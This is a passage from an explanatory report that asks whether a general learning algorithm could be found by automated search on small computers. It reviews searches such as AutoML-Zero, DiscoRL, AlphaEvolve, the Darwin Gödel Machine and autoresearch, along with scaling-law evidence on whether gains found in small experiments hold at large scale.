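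The large companies are looking for new ideas too. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study other designs. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Such an idea might make AGI possible but still require a lot of compute, and a company with a large data centre would have little reason to test it only on a gaming PC.

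## What have automated searches for learning algorithms found, and at what cost?

Computers have been searching for better learning methods since at least 1994, when Samy Bengio and colleagues evolved a learning rule for a network of four neurons. By 2026, AI agents were rewriting the code that trains language models. These searches have rediscovered several methods people already used, and one has produced a rule that outperforms many designed by hand. None has found a learner as general as a person. All of the searches save compute by judging candidates on small tests, and most of the recent ones also rely on a language model that probably took far more compute to train than the search uses.

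### Starting from empty programs

Many earlier searches arranged parts that experts had already designed. In neural architecture search, a program tries different ways of connecting the layers of a neural network, trains each version with an existing learning algorithm, gradient descent, and keeps the most accurate. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reports that in two years, better search spaces cut the hardware needed for comparable experiments from hundreds of GPUs to one. These spaces contained so many good designs that choosing at random often did nearly as well as more advanced methods.

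Real and colleagues, at Google, wanted to see how much a search could discover with less help. Their programs could use 65 operations from school mathematics, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. They left out calculus, so a program could use gradient descent only if evolution found a way to compute the slopes. Each program had three parts. Setup runs once at the start, Predict guesses the answer for an example, and Learn sees the right answer and changes the program's memory. The search works like this:

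1. Start with a population of 100 to 1,000 empty programs.
2. Pick ten programs at random and copy the one with the best score.
3. Usually, change the copy at random. The change can add or remove an instruction, rewrite a whole part, or alter one detail, such as which memory address an instruction reads.
4. Train the copy on ten examples and have it predict ten more. If all 20 predictions match those of an earlier program, reuse that program's score.
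5. Otherwise, run Setup, then alternate Predict and Learn on thousands of training examples. Stop early if the program falls short of a threshold based on the population's scores.
6. Run Predict alone on examples the program hasn't seen. Its score is its median accuracy over several tasks.
7. Add the copy to the population, remove the oldest program and return to step 2.

Many processes do this at once and regularly exchange programs. The tasks are also small. In the main experiment, a program had to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, in tiny pictures. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, which the search compressed to between 8 and 256. Each processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

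The main experiment used 10,000 processes for five days, so it could have tried roughly 10^13 programs. Real and colleagues don't give a total in FLOP, but if each core performs 10^10 FLOP/s, it comes to

10^4 cores × 4.3 × 10^5 seconds × 10^10 FLOP/s ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP

An H100 could do that much computation in about a day and a half, so this was a small-scale search. Each program used only one to five million FLOP on average.

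In a separate experiment, an evolutionary search rediscovered a two-layer neural network, including the calculation of the gradient, as a program of 14 instructions. A blind search for 14 operations from a set of 65 would have to cover 84 bits, not counting the choice of memory addresses, and 10^13 candidates cover only 43. But the researchers helped the search a lot by allowing only the operations that such a network needs, fixing the number of instructions, and generating the data with networks of the same design.

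The results also depended on how many tasks the researchers used to score each program. With a single task, evolution produced programs that already contained the right parameters and had nothing left to learn. Programs that could learn the parameters evolved only when the same program had to do well on many tasks, each with different parameters.

In the main experiment, evolution had less help because it had to search programs of any length, built from nearly all the operations. In 13 of 20 runs, it produced a program that beat a hand-designed two-layer network on tasks not used in the search. On full-size images, the best program scored 84.1%, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a simpler method. The best program added noise to its input, rescaled its gradients and combined the parameters from different stages of training, all of which were techniques researchers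 already used.

Evolution did produce working learning algorithms from empty programs, which partly answers Yampolskiy's claim that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch. However, the algorithms were short, and good ones were rare. Even for fitting a simple linear formula, with only the necessary operations allowed, just one random program in ten million did as well as the standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage was much larger on harder ones.

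The researchers also had to analyse the winning code by hand to work out which variables to adjust for new tasks. The language the code was written in had no loops, so evolution would have had to find each layer of a deep network separately. The language also couldn't express some standard techniques for recognising images.

### A learned rule for learning from rewards

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed extending automated search to the whole of AI. An AI-generating algorithm would learn a network's design, its learning algorithm, and the environments it learns in, all together. Clune cited evolution as a precedent because it is a simple process that produced human intelligence. He thought either this approach or designing AI by hand could be the first to produce a general AI.

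AutoML-Zero covered the first two on a small scale. DeepMind researchers have gone further with the second, in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The update rule determines how experience changes the agent's parameters. Most human-designed rules use a value function, which predicts future rewards. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that a computer learned from toy problems alone. In learning the rule, the computer developed its own alternative to the value function, and the rule achieved what the paper calls non-trivial performance on Atari video games.

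DiscoRL, a system described in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), scaled up the approach. Its update rule is a neural network, called the meta-network, whose parameters start out random. The meta-network takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss that the agent is trained to reduce. Hundreds of agents learn in parallel with the same meta-network, each in its own environment. The system measures how well they do and uses gradient descent to adjust the meta-network so that agents will learn better. The search therefore improves a single rule instead of mutating a population of rules.

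The agents also make extra predictions with no predefined meaning. The rule came to use these to identify important future events, such as large rewards or moments when the agent would be unsure what to do. DeepMind trained a first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of environments it hadn't seen. It trained Disco103 on the Atari games and both collections, and tested the two versions on three more games, including the dungeon game NetHack. On several benchmarks, DiscoRL beat or came close to the best existing rules. Training on more environments, and more varied ones, produced better rules.

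According to *GREMLIN* (2026), Disco57 needed about 600 million steps of experience for each Atari game, or 34.2 billion in total. At 15 steps a second, a typical rate for Atari agents, that is about 72 years of play. The paper also describes a smaller version that used 224.8 million steps. This version replaced each agent after 100,000 to one million steps, whereas DiscoRL's agents trained for 20 to 200 million. The smaller version's agents read a few numbers describing the game instead of images, so they should need less experience, but the researchers had not established that they finished learning. A search whose tests end too soon may favour rules that learn quickly at first over rules that eventually learn more.

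A learning rule that does well in single-player games may not do well when agents work together, because each agent's learning changes the situation its partner faces. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tests Disco103 in this cooperative setting.

### Language models that propose the changes

The searches described so far did not use any knowledge of programming. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system in which Gemini language models write the mutations. The system keeps a population of programs, gives some of the better ones to a language model, and prompts it to write improved versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user describes the problem, provides a first program to improve, and typically supplies the evaluator, which is the code that scores each program.

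One of AlphaEvolve's first successes was in multiplying matrices, which takes up most of the computation in a neural network. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. For two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. Applying the new method repeatedly to blocks of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about 10% fewer multiplications than the 1969 method.

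*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how AlphaEvolve was also used to search for better algorithms for learning games such as poker, in which players can't see all the cards. It found VAD-CFR, a new variant of a known approach in which a player gradually shifts towards moves that would have done better in earlier play. VAD-CFR outperformed the best existing methods. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by the system's second year, the company was using algorithms from it in critical parts of its infrastructure.

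Some of these searches take more compute than AutoML-Zero because each test takes longer. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a program that estimates how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. Each test ran a candidate program for about five hours on one GPU, so one GPU-year would cover about 1,750 tests. On an H100, each test would take up to about 6 × 10^18 FLOP.

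Automated searches also take people's time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Their choices helped determine what the search could find, but a FLOP total doesn't include their work.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Schmidhuber proposed a program called the Gödel machine, which would change its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. In practice, such proofs are almost never possible. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads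 the records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.

Agents are tested in stages to save compute. Every new agent tries ten tasks, and one that can still edit code tries 50 more. On the main benchmark, SWE-bench, only an agent that solves over 40% of these and ranks in the top two tries another 140. Testing all 80 agents on all 200 tasks would take 16,000 attempts. Testing in stages takes at most 4,800, plus 140 for each agent that reaches the last stage.

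The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started making several attempts and having a model choose the best. The improved code also helped other models, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%.

The archive also keeps agents that score poorly. Two ancestors of the winning agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only the latest version performed worse.

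The language model never changed. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training code and train a new model, but the experiment left this out because it takes too much computation. Even with a fixed model, one run took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in fees. Better models have since surpassed the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to near the maximum within two years.

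Several later systems change how the search itself works. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the procedure that picks parent agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which describes an agent that evolves training methods from scratch, cites Hyperagents as a system that can edit its own self-modification procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of an agent's whole line of descendants. This could help with a design whose main advantage is being easy to improve, which its own first score wouldn't show.

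### One GPU overnight

Karpathy (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI, set up a similar search on a single GPU. In his project autoresearch, an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether it improved, and keeps or discards the change before trying another. *Autoresearch*, a summary of the project, says this allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is bits per byte, which measures how many bits of information the model would need, on average, to reproduce each byte of new text, so better predictions give a lower score.

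Five minutes of training on an H100 uses about 10^17 FLOP, so a night of experiments uses 10^19. That is a thousandth of a GPU-year and less than half the compute AutoML-Zero used.

Anthropic uses a similar task to measure its own models. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times.

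Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Training a frontier model won't speed up by the same factor. Large training runs may already reach a third of a chip's rated speed, so using the chip better could make them at most three times faster. Any further gain would have to come from doing less computation.

### A better score or a new kind of learner?

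Most of these searches improved a known method, as measured by a fixed score. Anthropic's task is the clearest example, since the code must pass the same checks before and after it is changed. Autoresearch allows bigger changes, including to the network's design, but it still keeps whatever predicts text best after five minutes of training. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves how a language model uses its tools but doesn't change how the model itself learns.

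DiscoRL comes closest to finding something new, because it developed its own predictions and its own way of using them. But people designed the networks and decided that agents should learn by reducing a loss. A new kind of learner, such as the cortical algorithm that Byrnes has in mind, might differ in both respects. It might also do badly at first on benchmarks that suit existing methods, in which case most of these searches would discard it.

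Anthropic argues that this may not matter much. In its view, big new ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI agents are already good at that kind of work. This is a reasonable account of how language models have improved, but it doesn't show that small steps will lead to AGI on a small computer. Anthropic also says that progress could stall until someone finds an alternative to the transformer.

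Finding a learning algorithm would depend partly on choosing what to try. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had pursued an unproductive approach and asked its models to suggest a better next step. A separate model, which could see how each session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's next step 64% of the time. In another set of cases, where the researcher's next step had been good, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

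### Counting the guide

How much computation a night of autoresearch takes depends on whether you include training the agent that runs it. If the agent took 10^25 FLOP to train, about half the estimate for GPT-4, its training used a million times as much computation as the night's experiments. Including it would put the search far beyond small scale.

Someone deciding whether to try a search today needs to count only the compute for running the model, because the model already exists. A model with 10^11 active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it reads or writes. If it uses 100,000 tokens to plan and write each experiment, it performs 2 × 10^16 FLOP per experiment, a fifth of the compute used by the five-minute test. A hobbyist can therefore run such a search for very little money, and the company that built the model pays for its training.

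An estimate of how much computation it takes to find AGI from scratch should, however, include the model's whole training run. Dividing that computation among a million searches that use the model would assign each one 10^19 FLOP, about as much as a night of experiments, but the whole run has to be finished before even one search can use the model. Without a model to guide it, nobody could have run the same search in 1999, even on hardware that could handle the tests.

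The results also depend heavily on the model guiding the search. Anthropic gives every model the same training-code task, so the rise from 3 to 52 times came mainly from better models. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* attributes AlphaEvolve's creative changes to the code and mathematics that its language model read during training. Blind mutations usually break a program, whereas a model trained on millions of programs can propose changes that at least make sense. AutoML-Zero could try 10^13 candidates in a run, while the Darwin Gödel Machine tried 80 and autoresearch tries about 100 a night. These counts don't measure efficiency, because the searches solve different problems, but they show how much the newer searches rely on what their guiding models learned in training.

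The language model that guides a search doesn't have to be the biggest available. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, and reports a good balance of quality and cost with models that anyone can download. Using these models lowers the price of running a search, but companies still had to train them on an enormous amount of human writing.

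AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL used no language model, so they are better evidence of what a search can find without one. Only AutoML-Zero was clearly small-scale, and the best program it found classifies small images slightly better than a two-layer neural network.

### Why the tests have to be small

The compute a search needs is the number of candidates times the compute used to evaluate each one, so longer tests quickly make it impractical. The table shows how much compute the same number of candidates would need if each took 10^24 FLOP to train, the lifetime anchor. It leaves out DiscoRL, which adjusts one rule continuously, and the compute used to train the guides.

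| Search | Candidates | FLOP per test | FLOP for all tests | If each candidate needed 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero, main experiment | about 10^13 | 1 to 5 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^37 |
| Autoresearch, one night | 100 | 10^17 | 10^19 | 10^26 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | unknown | unknown | 8 × 10^25 |

If AutoML-Zero had fully trained every algorithm it tested, its search would have taken ten billion times as much computation as GPT-6 Astra's training run. With full training, even one night of autoresearch experiments would take as much computation as a frontier training run. If the Darwin Gödel Machine had trained a new model for each of its 80 agents, at 10^25 FLOP per model, it would have used 8 × 10^26 FLOP, almost as much as Astra's training run.

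Small tests work when early results indicate how good a candidate will eventually be. In text prediction they often do, but not always. In one Anthropic project, agents found a training method that didn't transfer cleanly to the company's production-scale models. Early results might be much less informative in a search for general intelligence, because a design that can master any job after years of learning might look no better than its rivals after five minutes.

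A small test could still help if it ruled out most of the bad designs. Suppose that one design in a million works. Testing a million designs at 10^16 FLOP each takes 10^22 FLOP, or one GPU-year. If the tests eliminate 99.9% of the bad designs and keep the good one, about 1,000 remain, and training them all at 10^24 FLOP each takes 10^27 FLOP. If the test results don't differ between good and bad designs, the search may have to train all million, which takes 10^30 FLOP. And if the good design does badly at first, the tests eliminate it, and using more compute in the final stage won't help.

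If general intelligence shows only after full training, a budget the size of Astra's could test about 1,000 candidates, which would narrow the possibilities by only 10 bits. The people and models that choose the candidates would have to supply nearly all of the design.

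## Do discoveries made on small computers hold at large scale?

Small tests can mislead a search into adopting changes that do nothing for large models, or into rejecting changes that look useless in a small model but would help a large one enormously. Both mistakes have happened in the development of language models. But the transformer, probably the most valuable discovery of the period, came from a small experiment.

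### The Bitter Lesson and scaling laws

In his influential 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the AI pioneer Rich Sutton described a pattern he traced back to the 1950s. As *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises it, researchers kept trying to build their own knowledge into AI systems, but breakthroughs more often came from simple algorithms that could make use of more computation.

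His argument is about which algorithms perform best once computation is plentiful, not how much computation it takes to find them. A short, general learning algorithm like the one Byrnes expects would fit it well. But the argument also gives a reason to be wary of small tests, since methods that rely on built-in knowledge can look best when there isn't enough computation for learning to overtake them.

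Scaling laws put numbers on the benefit of more computation. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the best-known one, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with their model Chinchilla:

**loss = 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28 + 1.69**

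N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. The last term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 0.06 + 0.25 + 1.69 = 2.00. Most of the avoidable loss, the 0.25, comes from too little data. The same computation could have trained a model of 25 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens, for a loss of 0.118 + 0.146 + 1.69, or about 1.95. With the best balance of parameters and data, matching GPT-3's loss would take about 10^23 FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used.

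If developers always choose the best balance, the formula simplifies to

**training FLOP = 5.4 × 10^19 ÷ (loss − 1.69)^6.5**

so ten times as much computation cuts the avoidable loss by about 30%. Curves like this let researchers predict a large run from small ones. If every new design simply shifted the curve by a constant factor, a search could do all its testing on small models.

### How a small test can miss a large gain

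Researchers measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach the same loss. An improvement is scale-dependent if this factor grows with the amount of computation used.

Suppose a change gives a 1.2-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP and a 10-fold gain at 10^24 FLOP, and the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in computation. That factor is 1.42, which gives the following gains.

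| Training FLOP | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 0.6 |
| 10^17 | 0.8 |
| 10^18 | 1.2 |
| 10^20 | 2.4 |
| 10^22 | 4.9 |
| 10^24 | 10 |

A gain below 1 means the change makes training less efficient. Karpathy's autoresearch uses about 10^17 FLOP per experiment, so it would discard this change.

Even a test of 10^18 FLOP could easily miss the improvement. On a curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small transformers, a gain of 1.2 times at that size lowers the loss from about 3.73 to 3.70. Losses also vary by chance between runs of the same design, and if their standard deviation is 0.02, the worse design will win about one comparison in seven. Eight runs of each design, using 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP in total, would identify the better one but would show a gain of only 1.2 times. A search would still prefer a rival change that gives a gain of 1.5 times at every scale.

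Testing each candidate at 10^16, 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP would reveal the upward trend and take only 11% more computation than testing at 10^18 alone. The searcher would then have to trust that the trend continues for another six orders of magnitude.

### Two changes account for most of the gains

Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), used data on published models to estimate how quickly algorithms had improved. Their estimate implies that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, tried to find out what accounted for this reduction.

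They first trained small transformers with one component changed at a time, such as the optimiser or how the network tracks word order. Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two. They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, were worth 7.9 times, although the separate gains multiplied to 21.7. Adding published estimates for other improvements, including better data, brought the total to about 76 times. This left a factor of 290 unexplained.

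The team then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^-0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^-0.067

C is the training computation in FLOP. The transformer's curve falls faster, so its advantage grows with scale. By these fits, an LSTM needs about 6 times as much computation to match a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, 90 times as much at 10^18 and 3,000 times as much at 10^22.

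Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress produced a total gain of 3,360 times at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the study's figure for a notable model in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between parameters and data, as in the GPT-3 example, accounts for a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. The first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain from the same decade of algorithmic progress may have been only about 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware.

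The exact size of the gain is much less certain than its growth with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Raising or lowering the difference between the two exponents by 25%, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might scale better.

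### The Chicago experiments

A team at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) studied the same question by reviewing successive versions of well-documented models, including the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families. The team picked out changes that kept reappearing and classed a change as compute-dependent if it helped mainly in large models (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*).

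In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added five of the changes to small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and counted how many training steps each version needed to match the original's loss. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, and rotary embeddings encode how far apart two words are. Multi-query and sparse attention simplify the step that passes information between words. FlashAttention performs the same calculation faster on a GPU without reducing the number of FLOP.

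| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two changes hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one, which fits the idea that they need a large model to work. But neither was an improvement even at 110 million parameters. The first three were supposed to help equally at every scale, yet roughly doubling the size of the model halved their combined gain. Each run also stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in full training, so some of the differences may reflect how quickly the models learned at first.

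Josephson says compute-dependent changes account for perhaps 99% of the historical gains. He doesn't show the calculation, but the share depends on how one measures it. The team estimates gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer, 4.8 to 7 times for sparse attention, and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Multiplied together, these come to between about 670 and 3,850 times, compared with 2.8 times for layer normalisation and rotary embeddings together. On a logarithmic scale, the compute-dependent share is 86% to 89%, a range that includes Gundlach and colleagues' 88%.

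The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both results depend heavily on the transformer. The XLab team took its figure for the transformer from the original 2017 paper and didn't test it. Ho and colleagues treated the transformer's advantage as a fixed multiplier and estimated it at only about 7, or 20% of the gains on a logarithmic scale.

### The transformer took a day and a half

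Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed a great deal of computation to develop and validate. The history of the transformer supports only part of this. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calculated that all the training runs in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used a total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The runs were done on one machine with eight GPUs, and a single H100 could do the same computation in about a day and a half.

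"Attention Is All You Need" reports that the smaller of its two main transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train and translated English into German better than a set of older models that together took 7.7 × 10^19. An improvement that depends on scale can therefore be obvious in a small test, if it is already large at that size.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the paper that introduced each one to estimate how much computation its development took. Nine needed a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. About half would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or with hardware no faster than eight H100 GPUs.

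| Innovation | FLOP used in the original paper | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 8 hours |
| AdamW, an optimiser | 1.8 × 10^19 | 15 hours |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 1.5 days |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalisation | 1.4 × 10^20 | 5 days |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 3 weeks |

This is the best evidence for small-scale search from the history of language models, but the totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that an idea still helps in large models. The list also contains only ideas that developers went on to use in large models, not the many others they didn't adopt. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that lots of innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

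The computation used to develop each new innovation is also growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that need a negligible amount. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP, or 100 GPU-years, in 2028. Barnett cautions that researchers with plenty of computation may use more than they need. Still, we would expect this rise if researchers had already found most of the ideas that are easy to spot in small models.

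Josephson mentions a disagreement with Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-sized runs. Josephson replies that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are small only by the standards of a leading company. A month-long search on 100 H100s uses about eight GPU-years, which is within the range for a small-scale search, so the two views are compatible on this point.

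### What small models can't test

Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), ran a larger set of small experiments. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times. Changing both was equivalent to increasing compute 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, much less than the 44 times given by multiplying the separate gains.

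Much of the six years of work on models made large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory. Small models rarely have these problems, so an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't measure the value of solving them. Patel and Han therefore don't conclude that the work achieved little.

The gain from better data may shrink as models grow. Careful filtering stops a small model from wasting its limited capacity on poor text, so a search on small models would favor filtering. A large model can absorb far more text, and removing too much means training it on the same pages many times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study which found that with enough computation, it is best not to filter the data at all.

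Other methods can't start working in a small model. Today's language models learn to reason partly by trying problems with checkable answers and being rewarded for correct ones. In a thousand attempts, a model that solves one problem in ten will produce about a hundred successes to learn from, while a model that solves one in a million will almost certainly produce none. Forethought reports that this kind of training also reaches its limit much sooner in small models, though nobody has measured exactly how its benefit grows with scale. Epoch AI suggests that this training would have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2.

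An outer search that tested this method only on very small models would therefore have rejected it, no matter how often it repeated the test. More computation per test would have helped, whereas more candidates would not. Forethought argues that scale-dependent improvements become easier to recognise as computation grows. By 2026, for example, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin.

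### Matching an older model for less

The main evidence on the other side is how quickly the computation needed for a given level of performance falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates in which it halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of about three to four a year. Some newer estimates are much faster. Epoch AI reports that a later study by Ho and colleagues, from December 2025, gave a main estimate of a factor of 6 a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across different groups of models.

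*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the MIRI researcher Aaron Scher, estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score fell among models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher picked a series of scores on an index that combines ten benchmarks. For each score, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold a year on an average that gave more weight to the lines he trusted most.

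| Estimate | Fall in computation per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher's best guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

Scher's individual lines range from 2 to 30,000 times a year, and some are based on only two or three models. A commenter said that newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and that some use more computation to answer each question, which training totals don't include. Scher accepted the first point but questioned the second, likening the shift toward models that reason at length to ordinary algorithmic progress. He didn't treat 16 or 57 as his own forecast.

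The estimates also measure different things. Patel and Han used a fixed, small budget, where scale-dependent improvements are worth least. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress can depend on which models are used for comparison. They took a series of increasingly large transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design. These models become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison the measured progress is zero.

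If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, one that first took 10^27 FLOP would need one GPU-year after about six and a half years. This helps in estimating how long an AGI would require large amounts of computation. It is much weaker evidence that someone could have found it on one GPU in the first place, because later developers know that the ability is possible and often know roughly how to get it. They may also use the larger model directly, as in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for 3% of its training computation. If BERT's own training is included, DistilBERT took 103% as much computation as BERT.

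Not all the savings come from copying. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of computation to train. Its developers had better methods and data, though they may also have used a larger model to help train it. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, compared with 31 million for a Llama model that performed no better. These cases suggest that the first way to reach an ability rarely needs the least computation, which supports the hope that AGI could eventually train and run on modest hardware. But DeepSeek's final run still took about 320 GPU-years, ten times the upper limit for a small-scale search, and Josephson says its most important methods work best at scale.

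### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

Some very small networks have done well on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, without imitating a larger model. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models did badly on them for years.

In 2025 Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network of 27 million parameters, and reported a score of 40% on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 32% on puzzles it doesn't publish, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A few months later Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the model into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3. She reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

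The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has two linked parts, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly, a design inspired by the brain. ARC Prize tested whether this design explained the result and found that an ordinary transformer of about the same size did nearly as well. Letting the network revise its answer repeatedly mattered more. The network had also trained on worked examples from the same puzzles it was later tested on, and ARC Prize concluded that most of its performance came from those examples rather than from skills learned on other puzzles.

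These networks are good evidence that a small, well-chosen design can beat much larger general models on one kind of problem, at least for a while. By mid-2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini can also write programs and answer questions about history, whereas each tiny network can solve only the kind of puzzle it trained on. Revising an answer repeatedly might also be useful in a general system, but a searcher can't determine that from a score on grid puzzles.

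### Would small models catch up anyway?

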